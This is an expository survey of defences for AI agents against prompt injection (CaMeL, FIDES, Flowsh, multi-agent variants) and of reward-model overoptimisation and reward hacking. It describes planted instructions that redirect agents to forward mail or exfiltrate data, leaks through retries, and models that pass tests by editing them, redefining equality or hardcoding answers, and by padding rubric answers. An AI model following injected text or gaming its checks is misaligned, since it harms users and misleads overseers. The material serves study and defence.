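The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read the notes, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read a budget, only Bob and Carol may receive a text based on both.

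Suppose an outsider has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward the user's whole mailbox. The line reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything, and the program has no step that forwards mail. The instruction can at most cause a wrong answer.

A wrong answer can still do harm. If the planted line makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, the program will try to send the right document to the wrong person. The CaMeL paper pointed out that using two separate models, as Willison proposed in 2023, doesn't prevent this. The labels prevent it because they mark the address as coming from the untrusted notes, and the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient. Unless the address is already on a list that the user trusts, the interpreter stops and can ask the user to approve it.

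The planted line might instead replace the document's name with that of a salary list. A policy can block the email if Bob, the recipient, is not allowed to read the list. If he is allowed to, the email breaks no rule and goes out with the wrong attachment.

The interpreter treats a legitimate address and a planted one the same way because both come from the notes. Clever wording therefore doesn't help an attacker at this step, but legitimate requests can also require approval.

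### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's security in two parts. The agent's tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, and the interpreter enforces the policies on every call. Untrusted text can determine which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

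How much this protects the user depends on the program the planner writes. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL on a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools to call. With policies switched off, two attacks succeeded this way, although the program never changed.

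Longer programs offer more branches to choose from. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, 24 of which depended on a model's output. Programs for AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, averaged 52 lines and four branches.

The trusted base includes the interpreter, the tools, the policies and the labels on incoming data, but not the quarantined model. The planner never receives the planted text, but it can still misunderstand the user and write a program that deletes the wrong file. A policy prevents this only if someone has written a rule that covers it. CaMeL also doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a source it trusts, such as a tool's description.

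CaMeL also does not check whether an answer is true. If a user asks for a summary of hotel reviews, a planted review can make the quarantined model recommend a terrible hotel. The agent only displays text, so CaMeL has no dangerous tool call to block, but the user may book the hotel.

Some requests deliberately let untrusted text control what an agent does. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, someone who replaces the file can change the payment. The CaMeL paper excludes this case from the attacks that CaMeL defends against. Garby and colleagues' own system failed in the same way, and they regard this as a limit of defences that track where data came from. To prevent it, the agent would have to recognise that the bill is suspicious, or refuse to pay any bill from a file.

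### Leaks through correct-looking labels

Tracking labels is difficult because a program can reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged. Suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" if the user's bank balance is below a certain amount. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a branch that depends on a secret changes it. If the balance is high enough, the program skips that branch, and the variable keeps its public label. Its value reveals that the balance is at least that amount, but the interpreter will still let the program send an email that depends on it.

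Garby and colleagues found this gap and others in CaMeL's interpreter. An untrusted value became trusted when it was inserted into text. CaMeL also retries failed programs in a loop that its label tracking doesn't cover. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on secret data, so each attempt can leak the answer to one yes-or-no question. Fourteen answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

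LLMbda is a small programming language for agents. A proof in Lean shows that its interpreter keeps secrets out of public outputs. Like most such guarantees, the proof does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes. It also assumes that developers have labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, has a weaker guarantee by design. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) prove that it blocks forbidden direct flows, such as copying a secret into an email. Someone who can observe the order of the agent's actions may still infer something about the secret, and the security model does not cover timing. Costa and colleagues argue that closing these gaps would require forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had used secret data.

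### Policies that miss the point

Even a perfect interpreter enforces only the policies it has. If a policy allows documents to be sent to any address in the company, an agent can still send one to the wrong colleague. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to do this.

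CaMeL's policies also check only one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant for a company's security team that must open a ticket for each incident, and resolve or escalate the ticket before it finishes. No check on a single call can enforce these requirements, because the assistant violates them by not making a call.

Their extension checks the planner's program before it runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, as in the TaxiNet studies, to search every path for a violation. If the checker finds one, the planner receives a description of it and tries again. The translation allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the checker may reject safe programs. CaMeLoT can also use a language model to turn a request in plain English into a formal rule, but someone should check that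 the rule means what the user intended, as with AI-written theorems.

### When agents instruct other agents

CaMeL's guarantee depends on the user's request being trustworthy, which can fail to be true when the "user" is another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One coordinated the work, one searched a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants.

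An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data and did not change their programs. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner received the planted instruction as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had met its contract, but the coordinator had violated the messaging agent's assumption that requests contain only trusted text.

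Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives requests and data separate channels. The interpreter rejects any request to another agent that depends on a tool's output, and labels stay attached when data pass between agents. The researchers tested this on a version of AgentDojo for several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models:

| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent protected separately | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
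| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are attack success rates. All the attacks that got past separate protection came through another agent's request. The tests ran without policies, so they show the effect of fixing the program in advance, not of checking each call.

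### The cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and team messaging. The revised CaMeL paper reported that the design completed 77% of them, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Others have since measured much larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks (30%).

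Policies seem to account for much of the difference. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two models. Without policies, it completed 67% of runs with one model and 71% with the other. Adding policies reduced both figures to 37.5%. Some tasks require actions that the policies forbid, such as making a payment based on an untrusted file.

Other failures occur because the planner has to write the whole program in advance, including code to process tool outputs that don't exist yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of every tool's output format. Stronger models handle this better. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Developers can switch to a better planner without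 weakening the protection against planted instructions, because the protection doesn't depend on how the model works inside.

The amount of extra computation also varies. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median AgentDojo task. In tests under attack, *AttriGuard* (2026) measured average running times of 165 seconds instead of 11 in one setting, and 105 instead of 14 in another. *Kairos* (2026) describes a design that needs less extra computation, adding 17.7% to the number of tokens in ordinary use. Its written policy decides most cases without calling a model, but a model judges the rest, so those decisions have no firm guarantee.

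### Asking for approval less often

A benchmark counts a task as failed if a policy blocks a necessary step, but a real agent can ask the user for permission. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it matches a protected agent that gets no help against an unprotected one that may do anything. Many products don't give agents that much freedom. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads data freely but asks the user before making other tool calls.

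Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals different agents would need on AgentDojo. All the agents used the same model, o3-mini:

| Design | Approvals needed for completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Labels, with all data shown to the planner | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59% |

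FIDES needs fewer approvals than simple labelling because it hides untrusted data in variables, as CaMeL does. Unlike CaMeL, it plans one step at a time, so the planner can open a variable when the next step depends on its contents. For example, the planner must read a to-do list before it can carry out the items. Opening the variable makes everything the planner does afterwards untrusted, and the policy then blocks consequential actions or sends them to the user for approval.

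FIDES can also ask a quarantined model for an answer of limited size, such as yes or no. A policy may accept that answer even if it comes from untrusted text, because an attacker can influence only one bit. That bit may still cause harm if a dangerous action depends on it, as with the delivery robot's detector.

Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues' own design, adds information about the policies to the planner's instructions so the planner can look for a plan that complies. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for data instead of approving each action. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of answering ten separate questions. But if the user overlooks a planted instruction in that email, they have also approved everything the instruction leads to.

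Randori, an agent by Garby and colleagues, lets the planner mark data as trusted in the program it writes before any untrusted text arrives. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both through a replaced payment file. But the planner can waive a rule by marking data as trusted, so it becomes part of the trusted base for that rule. Without this ability, another of the models completed 54% of runs instead of 65%.

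### Commands with unpredictable effects

All these designs work best with tools whose effects are clear in advance, such as sending an email. Programming agents mostly use a *shell*, which runs text commands, and one short command can start a program that reads hundreds of files. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks what a command actually does instead of trying to predict it.

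Flowsh runs each command in an isolated environment and records which files and websites the command reads. It holds back changes to files until the command has finished, then applies them if they comply with the policy. Network requests can't be undone, so Flowsh checks each one before it leaves the computer. It also stores labels with the files, because otherwise an agent could save untrusted text and later treat it as trusted.

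Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that required approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. On office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On a benchmark of shell tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower. In a separate test without approvals, none of the 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the researchers gave the attacker full control of the model's output after the injection.

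Current programming agents rely mainly on sandboxes and on approval by the user or another AI model. According to Anthropic figures cited by Kim and colleagues, users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its programming agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, but a person who has approved fifty harmless commands may not look closely at the next one. The approver is then a fallback much like the human operator in Tempe, who was not watching the road when she needed to intervene.

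Fewer approval requests should help, particularly if they contain the right information. Flowsh's requests show which protected files a command would change and where private data would go, whereas an ordinary request may show only the command. Kolluri and colleagues warn that attackers may try to manipulate what a request displays, and they leave the design of a safe display to future work. In counting approvals, they also assume that users accept every harmless action and reject every harmful one.

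Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do and whose text it processes. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. By the 3/F rule, this puts its failure rate below about 0.3% for attacks of that kind, though the researchers warn that attackers who adapt to the model may do better. That rate may be acceptable for an agent that sorts one person's own notes. An agent that can transfer money and receives email from strangers faces attackers who can keep trying, so a few extra questions before a payment are a small inconvenience compared with the possible loss.

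## Reward models: an opaque part that acts only during training

CaMeL and similar designs limit what a language model can do, but they don't make its answers true or helpful. Developers try to make them so through training. Nobody can write a formal specification of a helpful answer, so developers often train a second network, a *reward model*, to score answers as people would, and use its scores to train the language model. The reward model is usually not part of the finished product, but its scores strongly influence how the finished model behaves.

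### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a parcel company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions. Its staff read pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one in each pair. To build a reward model from these choices, engineers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs a single number, the score r, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. They then fit the scores to the staff's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

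P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If A scores 3 instead, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

Next, the assistant writes answers to new questions and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. After hundreds or thousands of these steps, the engineers stop and release the assistant.

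By the time the assistant is deployed, it has already learned the reward model's errors, and a monitor has no faulty scores to intercept. If the reward model overrated confident answers, the assistant will sound confident even when it is wrong. Running the reward model alongside the assistant wouldn't help, because it would still give those answers high scores. A monitor could catch a false delivery date only if it had other information, such as access to the parcel database. Correcting the reward model doesn't affect customers until the engineers retrain the assistant.

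### Equal accuracy, opposite behaviour

Engineers can check a reward model by measuring how often it predicts the right choice on comparisons it was not trained on. This open-loop measure reveals little about what an assistant will learn from the reward model. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built one reward model from each of two families of open language models, Qwen and Llama, using the same pool of comparisons. The Qwen reward model was more accurate when both had equal amounts of data, so the researchers trained it on only 3,000 pairs, after which both were right on 79.8% of new comparisons. They then used the reward models to train one assistant from each family, and asked the assistants ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist.

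| Assistant | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None yet | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The Qwen model gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty, so both assistants trained with it learned to invent more. The Llama model gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and its assistants typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Someone who knew only that both reward models were 79.8% accurate could not have predicted either result.

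These models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger reward models supplied the comparisons in place of people. A more capable reward model would probably recognise more of the inventions.

### When higher scores mean worse answers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as optimisation against a reward model continues. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then scored every answer with both a small model, whose score they optimised, and the large model, whose score they treated as the true reward.

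One way to optimise is *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes n answers and a program picks the one with the highest score. As in a Go program's search, this favours whatever the network overrates. To measure how far selection moves the answers away from the starting model, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

The sum covers every possible answer y. Q(y) is its probability under the starting model, and P(y) is its probability after selection. If the two are always equal, the KL divergence is zero. For best-of-n selection, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed a simple curve:

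true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how quickly answers improve at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull them down later. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve gives these values:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

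The best choice is n = 147. Beyond that, the selected answers get worse while their scores from the small reward model keep rising. With 24 million candidates, the selected answer is no better than one picked at random. The formula for the KL divergence gives only an upper limit, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes, so the true peak may come at a somewhat larger n.

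Gao and colleagues chose the shape of the curve using results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar curve, d(α − β ln d), with different values of α and β. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

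Two things may cause the gap between an answer's score and its quality. The first is random noise in the scores, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. This noise makes answers improve more slowly than their scores, but doesn't make them worse. The second, which probably explains the decline in quality, is that optimisation produces answers unlike any in the comparisons used to train the reward model. If longer answers were usually better in those comparisons, the reward model may give a very long answer a very high score, even when the extra length only wastes the reader's time.

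Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they tolerated more optimisation. A small network is easier to verify, but here a smaller opaque part made the safety problem worse. Training on more comparisons also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much more comparisons can help. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

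√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. If K is much larger than ln M, extra optimisation gains nothing and risks making answers worse. Because of the logarithm, M has to be squared before the useful K doubles. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best true reward closely followed the predicted dependence on M. By the formula alone, those 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by only about 40%.

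Developers can't avoid the problem by leaving out the reward model. Some methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimise, following the same curve as reinforcement learning.

All these experiments use a large model as the source of truth, so they don't measure errors in the human judgements themselves. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted the human judgements perfectly would still have taught the hand to fake the grasp.

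### Penalising distance from the starting model

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the score whenever the assistant moves away from the starting model:

reward = r(y) − λ · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

Averaged over the assistant's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, so engineers call this a *KL penalty*. The constant λ sets its strength.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses a known result about this formula. The assistant that earns the highest possible reward multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/λ), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward model overrates one answer by 1 point, that answer gets e^(1/λ) times too much weight compared with the others. This factor is 2.7 when λ = 1 and 148 when λ = 0.2. The paper proves that the loss from using an imperfect reward model grows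 exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/λ.

In practice, the penalty limits over-optimisation without correcting the errors. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect as stopping training early, since the true reward at any given distance from the starting model was no higher with the penalty than without it. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. In the experiments with Qwen and Llama, true reward levelled off instead of falling, which Wang, Du and colleagues attribute to the penalty. But 41% to 66% of the increase in scores had no matching increase in true reward, and the assistants that invented details or refused to answer had all been trained with a KL penalty.

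*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. An assistant can then raise its average score by almost always giving normal answers and very rarely giving one that gets an enormous, undeserved score.

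Suppose all the variation in scores is error, and the assistant increases the chance of a score above t to 1/t. This raises its average score by about 1 or more, whatever the value of t. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the starting chance of such a score is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e^(−t), which is not:

| Threshold t | KL divergence, heavy-tailed errors | KL divergence, light-tailed errors |
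|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With heavy-tailed errors, increasing t can make the penalty arbitrarily small while the assistant's answers remain no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed, extreme answers are so rare in the starting model that making them more likely always incurs a substantial penalty.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. An assistant that used the best result 1% of the time would increase its average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so more extreme scores may exist.

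Light tails are enough only if errors are also independent of true quality. A reward model might score excellent and terrible answers perfectly but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Even if its errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers when there are enough candidates, because only those can be scored far above their true quality. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence of this kind explains why Gao's group saw true reward fall.

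Engineers can also cap the scores, which removes heavy tails. This is reasonable when very high scores are probably errors, but it causes problems when extreme outcomes matter. For example, if engineers train a share-trading program on capped profits and losses, training penalizes a ruinous loss no more than a moderate one.

### Several reward models

If reward models make different errors, combining their scores should cancel out some of those errors. Early results were encouraging, including those in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Eisenstein and colleagues then tested how different the reward models have to be for this to work. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random starting point and the sample of text they learned from, and made five reward models from each.

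All 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary comparisons. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different pretraining helped the most. On a task of summarising online posts, a larger reward model judged that the summaries selected this way beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single one.

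Combining the reward models did not help with errors they all shared. In the comparison data for a general assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the combined score, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. An assistant trained to summarise posts doubled the length of its summaries. Another, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, because a summary with fewer claims can contain fewer errors.

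This agrees with a proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that adding more reward models brings the result closer to the ideal if their errors average out, but that shared errors remain. Reward models usually learn from the same comparisons, and often from much the same text, so they are more likely to share errors than the radar and laser in the emergency braking study, which fail in different conditions.

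Recent experiments with combining evaluators have been discouraging. When Wang, Du and colleagues trained an assistant on the lower of two scores, one from each family, judges preferred its answers to the starting model's in 61.4% of cases, compared with 66.6% when training used a single reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used several language models to evaluate answers to school mathematics problems. Late in training, the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as also happened with one evaluator.

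### Early stopping and fresh labels

In the best-of-n example, engineers could avoid all the decline by stopping at d = 2. But they can't find that point from the scores they are optimising, because those scores keep rising after it. *EvalStop* (2026) describes the same problem with the training loss, which falls whether or not the answers are getting better. Engineers therefore need to run a separate evaluation often. In a test of EvalStop on a generated set of training jobs, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1% because it detected the decline too late.

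A detector inside the training process can also signal when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when its detector found signs of over-optimisation produced answers that GPT-4 judged better than those produced with a KL penalty. Developers also need to validate the detector itself against human judgements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises developers to test the finished model on human judgements kept out of training, whatever score the reward model gives it.

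Stopping early also limits how good the assistant can become. The highest true reward on the best-of-n curve is α²/(4β), which is 1 in the example. Halving β would double this maximum, but lowering β requires a better reward model.

Engineers can improve a reward model by collecting new comparisons as training proceeds. The second reward model is then trained on answers unlike those in the first one's training data. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit. If engineers divide the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final true reward rises by βd · ln k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 8, the final true reward is 3.8 with one round and 6.6 with four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round.

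*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on small models, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, and it decreased most when each reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. For most methods, the gains became small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

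Fresh judgements can also correct individual scores during training. Wang, Du and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with the true reward for a random share of answers, and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had greatly overrated the answer. They made the penalty smaller when checks were more frequent, to keep the expected penalty constant. With no checks, judges preferred the trained assistant in 66.6% of cases. Checking 2% of answers with large penalties raised this only to 67.2%, while checking 20% with small penalties raised it to 71.4%. Rare large penalties make training erratic because a few answers dominate each update.

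In another test, the researchers checked only answers on which two reward models strongly disagreed. This gave the highest figure, 73.1%, though the benefit per check was about the same as for random checks. Slightly more answers than expected had a disagreement just below the threshold for a check. The assistant may have been learning to avoid checks, but the excess was small enough to be due to chance.

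In a real project, people would have to make these checks. If training takes 600 steps and scores 512 answers per step, as in these experiments, checking 20% of the answers means reading about 61,000.

### Rewards that people can read

For some tasks, engineers can replace the reward model with something legible. When they train a language model to program, they can run its code on a set of *unit tests*, each of which compares the output for one input with the correct result. Anyone can read the tests, and the score doesn't depend on hidden preferences about style.

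A program can still pass its tests without being correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists ways programming agents have passed tests without solving the problem, such as changing the tests or writing code that recognises the test inputs. For instance, a program that should sort any list could contain the correct answers for the five lists in its tests.

The ImpossibleBench benchmark measures this with tasks that no honest program can pass. According to *Truthgate* (2026), leading models often pass them anyway. Some redefine equality in the programming language so that a wrong result counts as equal to the right one. This is the same trick as redefining the plus sign in Lean, but a unit test has no proof-checking kernel and no exact theorem to read.

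*SpecBench* (2026) uses a second set of tests that the agent never sees. It has 30 large tasks, from file readers to operating system kernels. The visible tests cover one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combine features as real users would. The difference between the two results shows how far the agent has worked to pass the visible tests instead of meeting the specification. Hidden tests remain useful only while they stay out of training, because a model can learn to satisfy them too.

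When no program can check an answer, developers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with weights. A language model acts as the judge and decides which criteria the answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

A rubric for a question about pregnancy might include "explains that blood plasma increases more than red blood cells" and "advises seeing a doctor". People can read and argue about these criteria, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters.

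*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training can go wrong even when the judge applies the rubric correctly, because the rubric leaves things out. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes one such case, in which judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, so the model learned to include more. Its answers became more complete but less concise and less accurate. The model could satisfy the safety criteria by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

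An engineer could have found this gap by reading the rubric and asking what would happen if an answer included everything. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for such defects and repairs them before training. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so the model never optimises the same rubric twice.

However, the judge is still an opaque network with its own biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave judges known biases to study how models learn to exploit them. Because they knew the bias, they could identify when the exploitation began. In ordinary training, several unknown biases act at once and are much harder to separate.

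In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how cheating on programming tests spreads to other behaviour. *Truthgate* summarises the study as finding that tricks models learn in real programming environments used for training can generalise to broader misbehaviour. Engineers therefore can't work out the worst effect of a gap in a test file by looking at the programming task alone. This is a reason to fix faulty tests before training, even if the resulting code is never used. *Truthgate* itself checks what programming agents report against a record that they can't edit.

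### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model's errors are hard to identify once they have been trained into the assistant, so the best time to find them is before that training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes one approach, in which reward models write a critique of an answer before scoring it. A person can check the critique for factual mistakes, but a sensible critique doesn't prove that the score was based on it.

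Other researchers examine the network's internal values with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites thousands of internal values as a combination of a few *features*. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a refusal or a bulleted list. *SAFER* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find safety-related features in a reward model, then used those features to alter the training comparisons, both to reduce and to improve how well the reward model scores safety. *SteerRM* (2026) used features to correct a reward model's bias toward certain formats without retraining the model.

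*BiasReducer* (2026) points out that breaking a reward model's internal values into parts does not determine which part represents length, flattery or confidence. It therefore trains chosen parts to represent attributes that the researchers have named in advance. This works only for biases that someone already suspects.

Engineers can also test for specific biases without looking inside the reward model, by removing one element from an answer and scoring it again. Wang, Du and colleagues did this for eight elements, including formatting, disclaimers and lists of resources. Formatting accounted for 35% of the undeserved increase in scores for the Qwen assistant trained with the Qwen reward model, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. All eight elements together accounted for between 6% and 30%, and adding length raised the total to at most about half. The rest included behaviors such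 as inventing details, which the researchers found only by asking about things that don't exist.

Some interpretability researchers now judge inspection by its practical use. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Neel Nanda's team turned to methods whose value it can test on safety problems in current models. One example that influenced Nanda was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness.

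Inspecting the finished assistant might also catch some errors that it learned from the reward model. For example, a monitor could flag a delivery date if the assistant's internal activity showed that it was making the date up, even though the reward model had taught it to invent such details. Engineers would first have to show that the monitor interpreted this activity correctly, which is difficult if the monitor is also a trained network.

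## Proposals to place powerful AI behind a verifier

Developers can't read a trained model to find out everything its reward model taught it. They could instead let a powerful AI act only when a separate program has shown that the action is safe enough. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed this under the name *guaranteed safe AI*. Their design has three components:

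- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* provides a proof that the AI meets the specification, as long as the world model is right.

As with a proof assistant, the AI can be opaque because something simpler checks its work. But in addition to the mathematical statement that a proof assistant needs, this design needs a mathematical description of part of the real world.

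The researchers graded the possible versions of each component. World models range from none, through opaque trained networks that simulate the world, to models audited by experts or proved consistent with physical laws. Specifications range from none to a complete description of what people want. Verification ranges from no numerical guarantee, through testing, to formal proof. A high grade for one component doesn't make up for a low grade elsewhere, because even a flawless proof is weak evidence about the real world if it relies on an unreliable simulator.

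### One change to a power grid's schedule

Suppose an AI plans the electricity supply for a region where demand will reach 850 megawatts tomorrow evening. Ten gas plants are due to supply 100 megawatts each. To save fuel, the AI proposes replacing one plant with a battery that supplies the same amount.

1. The world model gives each plant a 1% chance of failing during the evening and the battery a 0.1% chance, and treats the failures as independent.
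2. The specification requires that the change must not make a power shortage more likely than it is under the existing schedule.
3. The verifier compares the two schedules. Under either one, the region can lose one unit and still have 900 megawatts, but losing two causes a shortage. With ten plants, the chance of losing at least two is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 0.43%. With nine plants and the battery it is 0.35%, so the verifier approves the change.

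If the AI instead proposed switching off the tenth plant without replacing it, any single failure would cause a shortage. The chance of a shortage would be 8.6%, so the verifier would reject the proposal and the existing schedule would stay in force.

A real grid has too many possible states for such a short calculation, and its voltages change continuously, so the AI would have to supply a certificate along with its plan. One kind is a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number to every state of the grid, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number always falls until the grid reaches its normal state, the grid will settle after a disturbance. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for a British research programme, suggests training neural networks to find such functions. A separate checker then has to confirm that the number falls from every state in the world model.

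### How ARIA's plans changed

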